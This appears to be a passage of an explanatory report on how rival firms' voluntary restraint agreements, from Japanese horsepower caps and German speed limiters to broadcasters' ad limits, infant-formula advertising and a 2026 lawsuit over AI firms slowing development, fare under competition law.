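The engines were often more powerful than advertised. Garage Dreams' *Why Are Japanese Cars Limited To 276hp?* reports that one version of the Nissan Skyline GT-R, officially within the limit, usually produced 330 to 340 horsepower when enthusiasts tested it. The site also mentions a Mitsubishi that supposedly had 50 horsepower less in Japan than in the United States.

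Power ratings are inexact even when nobody has a reason to misstate them. The Auto Channel's *Toyota, Honda Roll Back SAE Horsepower Estimates* (2005) describes how a stricter American test cut the Toyota Camry's rating from 210 horsepower to 190, or about 10%, although the car had not changed. The Skyline's discrepancy was 20% or more, which is hard to attribute to the testing method, though an enthusiast site is a weak source for the exact figure.

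Understating power is an unusual kind of deception because customers get more than they paid for and have no reason to complain. Rivals that did the same had no reason to complain either. The cap stopped companies from competing over advertised power, much as cigarette companies once agreed to stop quoting tar levels.

The 280-horsepower cap did hold back some cars. A post in *Since the "Gentlemen's agreement" has expired*, a thread on a Lexus owners' forum, relays a Japanese newspaper report from June 2004. According to the post, Japanese companies had designed brakes and suspensions around the cap, while importers were free to sell 400-horsepower Porsches. The companies were also building stronger versions for export, and making each car to two standards was wasteful. The post says the association had decided to end the cap for these reasons.

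Many accounts instead credit Honda with breaking the agreement that October, when it launched a new version of its Legend saloon. Honda (2004) advertised the car with 300 metric horsepower and hoped to sell 500 a month in Japan. But in August another forum user, GlobeCLK (2004), had written in *Gentleman's Agreement removed* that the cap was gone and that a 300-horsepower Legend would be the first car to exceed it. An anonymous post is poor evidence of the association's reasons, but this one was right about the car two months before the launch. Honda was probably the first to exceed the cap after the whole industry had agreed to drop it.

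The original reason for the cap had also weakened by then. Figures from JAMA, the carmakers' association, show 8,326 road deaths in 2002. If the companies had adopted the cap to avoid a law, they now needed it less. According to a GlobeCLK post, the companies had meant the cap to run for three years but kept it when the economy weakened, because a power race would have been expensive. If so, the cap lasted because it softened competition, but the post gives no source.

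### Germany's speed limit with an exit fee

Motoring journalists report that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Audi agreed to limit their cars electronically to 250 km/h (155 mph), but they disagree about when the agreement began. Jalopnik's *Why Did So Many German Performance Cars Cap Their Top Speed* traces it to the Green Party's campaign for an autobahn speed limit in the 1970s. Anschutz (2026), in *Why 155 MPH Became The Top Speed For So Many Cars*, dates it to the 1980s, which fits better because the Greens did not become a national party until 1980.

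The carmakers wanted to show that Germany did not need a speed limit on its motorways. Jalopnik suggests that they succeeded, since much of the autobahn is still unrestricted, but this may overstate the agreement's effect. Many German drivers and politicians opposed a limit for their own reasons, and capping cars at 155 mph does little to show that drivers can be trusted without a legal limit.

Porsche never joined, and the others have since made money from the cap. One BMW M5 could reach 190 mph without its limiter, and buyers could pay for a "Driver's Package" that raised the limit. BMW sells a similar package that lets the current M2 reach 177 mph. Independent tuners remove the limiter for a few hundred dollars.

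Suppose one buyer in ten would pay an extra $2,500 for a higher top speed and the others don't care. A company that removed the limiter from every car would find it hard to charge anyone for the extra speed. If it keeps the limiter and charges those buyers to remove it, it earns an extra $250 per car on average. The cap is then no longer much of a sacrifice, so the companies have little reason to abolish it.

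### Volvo's cap

Volvo acted alone when it limited all its new cars to 180 km/h in 2020, a step it had announced in March 2019. Some earlier Volvos could reach 250 km/h, according to Zero2Turbo's *Every New Volvo Now Limited To 180 KM/H* (2020). The company offered no package to lift the limit. In its 2020 statement, Volvo said that carmakers should take steps that save lives "even if this means losing potential customers".

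The cap was still in place in 2026. Volvo's January data sheet for its new electric EX60 lists a top speed of 180 km/h for all three versions (Volvo Cars, 2026). The most powerful version has about 670 horsepower, more than twice the old Japanese limit, and reaches 100 km/h in 3.9 seconds.

When Volvo capped its cars at 180 km/h, it gave up speeds that few of its customers could use legally, but kept the acceleration that helps to sell electric cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, told The Autopian that drivers of more powerful vehicles are more likely to exceed the speed limit. Most speeding happens well below Volvo's cap. Håkan Samuelsson, Volvo's chief executive at the time, acknowledged that the cap was not a cure-all.

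The cap did hurt Volvo in Germany, where *All Volvo cars now limited to 180km/h* (Mahoney, 2020) reports pressure from buyers. The harm can't be measured from Volvo's sales, because the cap arrived in the same spring as the pandemic. *Volvo Limits Speed To 180 Km/h* (Kane, 2020) notes that a lower top speed may also benefit electric cars, so the cap would do less harm as Volvo sells more of them.

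The most likely explanation is Volvo's reputation for safety, which it had spent decades building. The cap would have hurt BMW or Porsche far more. The managers may also have meant what they said about saving lives, but a company whose customers rarely drive that fast risks little by saying it. Volvo can end the cap whenever it likes, but because it never made the cap depend on its rivals, none of them can end it by cheating.

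### How the agreements ended

| Case | Trigger | Outsiders | Ease of checking | Workarounds | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillers, television, 1948–96 | Hostility to liquor after Prohibition | Beer and wine | Easy | Few | Sales fell and members wanted to compete with beer |
| American carmakers, 1957–62 | Fatal crashes and fear of Congress | No major American carmaker | Hard | Secret teams and "optional" parts | Members cheated, then Ford and Chrysler left |
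| Japanese power cap, 1989–2004 | Road deaths | Imported cars | Easy in brochures, harder in engines | Understated power | The association apparently dropped it, mainly because of imports |
| German speed cap, from the 1980s | Calls for an autobahn limit | Porsche | Easy | Paid packages and tuning | No formal end, but many exceptions |
| Volvo, from 2020 | Its own safety aims | All its rivals | Easy | None from Volvo | In force in January 2026 |

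Outsiders became a problem for these agreements only when members wanted the customers they were losing to them. Competition from outsiders did not decide how long the agreements lasted. The racing agreement was the shortest of the four, even though every major American carmaker had joined it. The distillers put up with beer commercials for decades, and the Japanese companies put up with imports for 15 years.

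A better guide to how long restraint lasts is how easily firms can check on each other. A company can't hide a whiskey commercial on national television, and Seagram had drawn the president's attention within three months of its first one. The carmakers could hide their conduct, so each had reason to suspect the others and to cheat as well. The Japanese cap lasted longer, perhaps because companies could build engines that exceeded it while advertising figures that complied, so none of them had to leave the agreement.

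Restraint also seems to last longer when it costs little. If GlobeCLK is right, the Japanese companies set their cap at the power of the strongest car then on sale in Japan, so at first no company had to drop an existing model. The German and Volvo caps affect only speeds that most drivers never reach. The distillers' ban became expensive only when their sales began to fall. However, these five cases are all well known, and agreements that collapsed within months have left fewer traces.

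Fear of regulation helped start all four agreements, but it is less useful for explaining when they ended. The distillers and the American carmakers both abandoned their agreements while politicians were still threatening them. The Japanese agreement was the only one that ended after the original problem had clearly eased. The wish to save money probably helped produce the American racing agreement and may have prolonged the Japanese cap, but there is little sign of it in the German case, where the companies kept competing over acceleration and technology.

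The Autopian has called for a new gentleman's agreement to limit the power of electric family cars, because a stronger electric motor adds little to the cost of a car. Such an agreement would have to include American, Korean, Japanese and German companies. A carmaker can also change an electric car's power with software after a regulator or a rival has tested it. The Autopian also suggests letting drivers unlock full power through a menu, which would be an even easier way round the limit than BMW's paid package.

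## When joint restraint breaks competition law

If carmakers agreed to limit the power of electric cars, they might save lives, but competition authorities could fine them for it. Competition law exists to keep rivals competing, and joint restraint is an agreement to stop competing over something.

An agreement between competitors to restrain themselves can protect some people at the expense of others. If television stations agree to show fewer commercials, viewers see more of each programme. But advertisers then compete for less airtime and pay more for it, and they may pass the cost on to their customers. The stations can therefore have formed a cartel even though their agreement benefits viewers.

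### Two ways to judge an agreement

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. The federal court ruling *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (Greene, 1982) explains the two tests they use.

Some agreements are automatically illegal, or illegal "per se". Price-fixing is the clearest example. An agreement to produce less usually counts too, because a smaller supply normally raises the price. Once a court puts an agreement in this category, it presumes the agreement is harmful and won't consider the members' reasons.

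Courts judge other agreements case by case, under the "rule of reason". They look at the industry and the agreement's history and effects to decide whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Greene gives the example of two plywood manufacturers that agree on standard grades. Buyers can then compare prices more easily, which helps competition, but the manufacturers can also fix prices more easily because their products are now the same.

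Even this test leaves out much of what the public might care about. An American engineers' society barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to poor and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that judges could not overrule that decision. This is a problem for firms that restrain themselves jointly, because they usually argue that competition would otherwise push them into doing harm.

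### The broadcasters' limits on commercials

From 1952 the National Association of Broadcasters ran a code of conduct for television. By 1978 the stations that subscribed to it accounted for about 85% of viewing. The government challenged three sets of rules in the code, and Greene ruled on them in March 1982:

| Subject | Main limit for stations affiliated with a network | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
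| Advertising time | 9½ minutes an hour in prime time, 16 at other times | Left for trial |
| Interruptions | Usually four an hour in prime time, with at most four commercials in a row | Left for trial |
| Several products in one commercial | Not allowed in less than 60 seconds, unless they formed a single message | Automatically illegal |

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (1979), the code artificially reduced the supply of advertising time and suppressed price competition between stations.

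For example, suppose a town has two stations, and the price of a minute of advertising depends on how many minutes they sell in total.

| Minutes of commercials per hour | Price per minute | Each station's hourly income |
|---|---|---|
| Both show 16 | 100 | 1,600 |
| One shows 12, the other 16 | 125 | 1,500 and 2,000 |
| Both show 12 | 150 | 1,800 |

If only one station cuts its commercials, it loses 100 an hour and its rival gains 400. If both cut, each gains 200. Viewers then get four more minutes of programme an hour on each station, and advertisers pay 3,600 for 24 minutes across the two stations, instead of 3,200 for 32.

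The association replied that its code was voluntary, but Greene rejected this defence. Subscribers had agreed to obey the code, and the association checked samples of their broadcasting records and could suspend those that broke the rules. A suspended station lost only the right to display a seal of approval, but an official had testified that stations disliked being known for "bucking what appears to be a good system".

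The association also argued that without the code, either viewers would see many more commercials or the government would have to regulate them. Greene held that he could not consider this argument even if it was true. Economists have used a similar argument for letting firms coordinate to pre-empt a law.

### Why one rule failed without a trial

The rule against advertising several products stopped a company from splitting a 30-second commercial between two of its products. It had to buy a full minute instead, which could cost well over $100,000 more on a popular network programme. Small companies suffered most, because one with a single successful product could not use part of its 30 seconds to launch another, while a larger competitor could afford the full minute.

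The broadcasters said the rule spared viewers from clutter. But it let a company advertise six products in a minute and not two in half a minute, even though two would have been less crowded. That difference is hard to explain except by the extra airtime the rule made companies buy.

Greene compared the rule to a 1965 case about macaroni. Pasta manufacturers had agreed on a standard mix of ingredients, which reduced demand for durum wheat and so lowered the price they paid for it. A court found the agreement automatically illegal, although the agreement appeared to be about recipes. The broadcasters had instead increased demand for something they sold.

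Judge Greene was more cautious about the limits on advertising time. Airtime is limited, and stations had to serve the public interest to keep their licences, so they might have shown no more commercials without the code. He suggested how each side could prove its case. If stations outside the code charged less for similar airtime, the code was probably raising prices. If they showed just as few commercials as subscribers did, something else was probably limiting supply.

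The government already had some evidence about motives. In 1963 the code's staff had written that a proposed reduction in prime-time advertising offered "obvious revenue opportunities for all". Former officials, however, swore that they had only wanted to protect viewers from too much advertising.

The two sides settled before trial, so nobody proved in court that the limits on advertising time had raised prices. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982) required the association to cancel all three sets of rules and barred it for ten years from adopting new limits on the amount, length or placement of television commercials. The association admitted nothing. Each station could still set its own limits, and the broadcasters could still jointly ask for a law. The U.S. Department of Justice also agreed not to oppose a request to set aside Greene's ruling,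 according to its *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982).

The broadcasters might well have lost. The following year, the U.S. Department of Justice argued in a Supreme Court filing, *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Affirmance*, that American college sport's joint television rules were not automatically illegal but failed the case-by-case test. The court struck the rules down in 1984.

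### Baby formula and the people who recommended it

American makers of infant formula gave up advertising to parents for about 50 years. *Physicians, Formula Companies, and Advertising* (Greer and Apple, 1991) traces this restraint to 1912, when Mead Johnson began promoting a milk additive for babies only to doctors. The package had no instructions, so mothers had to ask a doctor how to use the additive. In 1932 the American Medical Association required companies that wanted its approval to give feeding instructions only to doctors. Horlick's refused and lost the right to advertise in the association's journals.

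Mead Johnson told doctors in 1930 that it was acting out of "enlightened self-interest" rather than altruism. A doctor's recommendation could be worth more to the company than an advertisement, and doctors kept control of their patients' feeding.

By 1988 Abbott and Bristol-Myers, which owned Mead Johnson, held nearly all of the American infant formula market. Nestlé, absent since the 1940s, returned in 1988 through its Carnation company. It soon advertised a formula on television and quickly won between 2% and 4% of the market. Bristol-Myers then joined the baby-food company Gerber in advertising a formula directly to parents.

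The American Academy of Pediatrics objected to formula companies advertising to the public. It stopped accepting money from companies that did so, and turned down $760,000 that Mead Johnson and Gerber had pledged. In 1990 it told a Senate subcommittee that such advertising would discourage breastfeeding, interfere with doctors' advice, confuse parents and affect the price of formula. Greer and Apple also worried about breastfeeding, but they noted that the academy had not mentioned the effect on its own profession. Formula companies paid for doctors' research, conferences and social events, and might spend less on these if they could appeal directly to parents.

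Nestlé saw the ban on advertising as a way to keep it out of the baby formula market. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *FTC v. Abbott Laboratories* (1994), new mothers generally kept buying the brand their baby had in hospital, although the main brands were about equally nutritious. The established companies gave hospitals money and free formula. In the lawsuit described in the Los Angeles Times' *Jurors Reject Antitrust Case Against Maker of Baby Formula* (1995), Nestlé complained that a newcomer that could not advertise to parents would need a large sales force to win over hospitals and doctors.

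The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began to investigate after the heads of food programmes for poor families complained that infant formula makers were raising prices at the same time. An FTC official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Infant-Formula Makers Face Price-Fixing Probe* wondered whether the voluntary ban on advertising made it "easier to keep prices above competitive levels".

The paediatricians and Nestlé could both have been right, since advertising may discourage breastfeeding and a ban on it may also protect established brands. The free samples are better evidence of the companies' motives. If the companies had given up television advertising to protect breastfeeding, they would presumably also have stopped sending new mothers home from hospital with formula. They continued, perhaps because the samples won them customers.

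### What the formula cases decided

In June 1992 the FTC accused Abbott of colluding with other infant formula makers to prevent advertising to consumers. Mead Johnson and American Home Products, the third large producer, settled at once. Abbott settled in 1993. The Tan Sheet's *FTC Infant Formula Suit Charging Abbott With Restricting Consumer Advertising* reports that Abbott agreed not to work with competitors to restrict such advertising, and not to ask third parties to pressure those competitors. Abbott paid nothing, and could still lobby the government and exchange safety information with competitors.

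The FTC had also accused Abbott of rigging bids in 1990 to supply formula to a food programme in Puerto Rico. A judge rejected that charge in May 1994, finding that Abbott had a plausible explanation for its bid, according to The Tan Sheet's *FTC "Failed to Show" Abbott Collusion With Infant Formula Competitors*. The case was about bids, so the ruling did not make agreements on advertising lawful.

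Nestlé's own lawsuit did concern advertising. It sought $250 million from Abbott, accusing the company of conspiring with the paediatricians' academy to discourage direct advertising and keep competitors out. In June 1995 a jury found for Abbott, and The Tan Sheet's *Nestle infant formula antitrust suit ends with jury verdict* reports that the jury also cleared the academy. The same year, Abbott, Bristol-Myers and the academy settled a broader Texas lawsuit for $1.25 million, mostly in free products, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general.

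Abbott had therefore promised the FTC that it would avoid conduct that no court had found illegal. Neither the settlement nor the jury's verdict is good evidence of whether the advertising ban raised prices. A company may settle a weak case to save legal costs, and the jurors may have doubted only that there was a conspiracy.

Governments can impose the same limit without breaking competition law. In 1981 the World Health Organization adopted a code against advertising infant formula to the general public. Greer and Apple report that only the United States refused to endorse it, partly because of concerns about restraint of trade.

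### German carmakers and the size of a tank

In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law, fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned their exhaust. Daimler, the owner of Mercedes-Benz, also took part but escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage lungs. Carmakers can remove most of these gases by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. A car that uses more fluid can run cleaner, but it needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies' engineers met regularly and agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission found that the companies had assured one another that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required, although they had the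 technology to do so.

A carmaker might have won customers with a cleaner car, so this was joint restraint too. But unlike a limit on pollution, it took away a benefit that competition might have brought the public. The companies had not fixed prices, and the Commission reduced their fines because it had never before punished a cartel only for holding back technology.

It objected to only some of what the engineers had discussed. They could, for example, agree on a standard tank opening, which let drivers fill up with the fluid at any pump and did not stop any company from building a cleaner car.

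### When European companies may agree to do better

European law gives companies more room than American law to defend an agreement that benefits the public. In June 2023 the European Commission published guidance on agreements between competitors that pursue environmental or social goals. Some of these agreements, such as a promise by rival companies to use less plastic in their own offices, raise no concern because they hardly affect competition.

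Companies can also set a common standard, for instance on packaging. The guidance treats such a standard as unlikely to harm competition if the companies develop it openly, let others join, force nobody to take part, leave everyone free to go further and share no more commercially sensitive information than the standard requires. If they hold more than 20% of the market between them, the standard must also not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. The German carmakers' understanding would have failed these conditions because it discouraged companies from going further.

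An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful if it is necessary, leaves enough competition and gives buyers a fair share of the benefit. Suppose washing-machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models, which raises the price of a machine by 40. A buyer saves 20 on electricity and benefits from cleaner air worth 30 to her. Her total benefit exceeds the price increase by 10, so the agreement could be lawful. The Commission approved a real agreement of this kind more than 20 years before it wrote the guidance.

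Now suppose the cleaner air benefits people in another country instead. The total benefit is still 50 and the cost 40, but the buyer is 20 worse off, so the agreement fails. The guidance gives the example of clothes made from cotton grown with less water and fewer chemicals. Most of the environmental benefit goes to people who live near the cotton fields rather than to the buyers.

This condition stops companies from making customers pay for good deeds they didn't choose. But it makes joint restraint hardest to defend when it protects people who aren't the companies' customers. The market gives these people little protection, because customers rarely punish companies for harming others.

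### The lawsuit over slowing down AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow their progress together for safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers first have to show that the companies made an agreement rather than merely expressing the same opinion. If they do, the companies' safety concerns may not help much, since the engineers' society also argued, unsuccessfully, that competition endangered the public. A company that slows down by itself, as Anthropic did when it paused releases in November, runs much less risk.

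Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies could begin work without one. The subscribers do not object to the companies asking for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, however, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies one, because they could use it to collude.

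### What separates lawful from unlawful restraint

No single feature makes joint restraint lawful, but the cases and the European guidance suggest what makes it safer.

| Feature | Safer | Riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | Each firm for itself, or a government | Rivals together |
| What it affects | Little that customers pay for | Price, supply, quality or new technology |
| Firms that want to do better | Can go further | Have to hold back |
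| Newcomers | Can reach customers as before | Lose their best way to reach customers |
| What rivals tell one another | Technical and safety information | Prices, costs and marketing plans |
| Who benefits | The customers who pay for it | Mostly the firms, or strangers |

The table omits good intentions because they matter little in an American court. Greene noted that the government can win by proving either a harmful purpose or a harmful effect, so broadcasters who sincerely wanted to spare viewers could still have lost.

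Congress can give an agreement a narrow exemption from competition law. A draft clause submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would require anyone relying on its exemption to prove that they acted in good faith and only for the permitted purpose. The exemption would not cover price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of price information.

An agreement among carmakers to limit electric cars' power would be legally risky in both Europe and the United States. Buyers pay for acceleration, and the limit would work only if it covered nearly the whole market. In Europe the carmakers could argue that their customers are also pedestrians and would be safer crossing the road, but they would need evidence that the added safety was worth more to those customers than the lost power. In the United States the safety argument would probably not count. The carmakers could ask Congress for a law or an exemption,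 as the cigarette companies did before they stopped advertising on television. A carmaker that did not want to wait could limit its own cars, as Volvo did.
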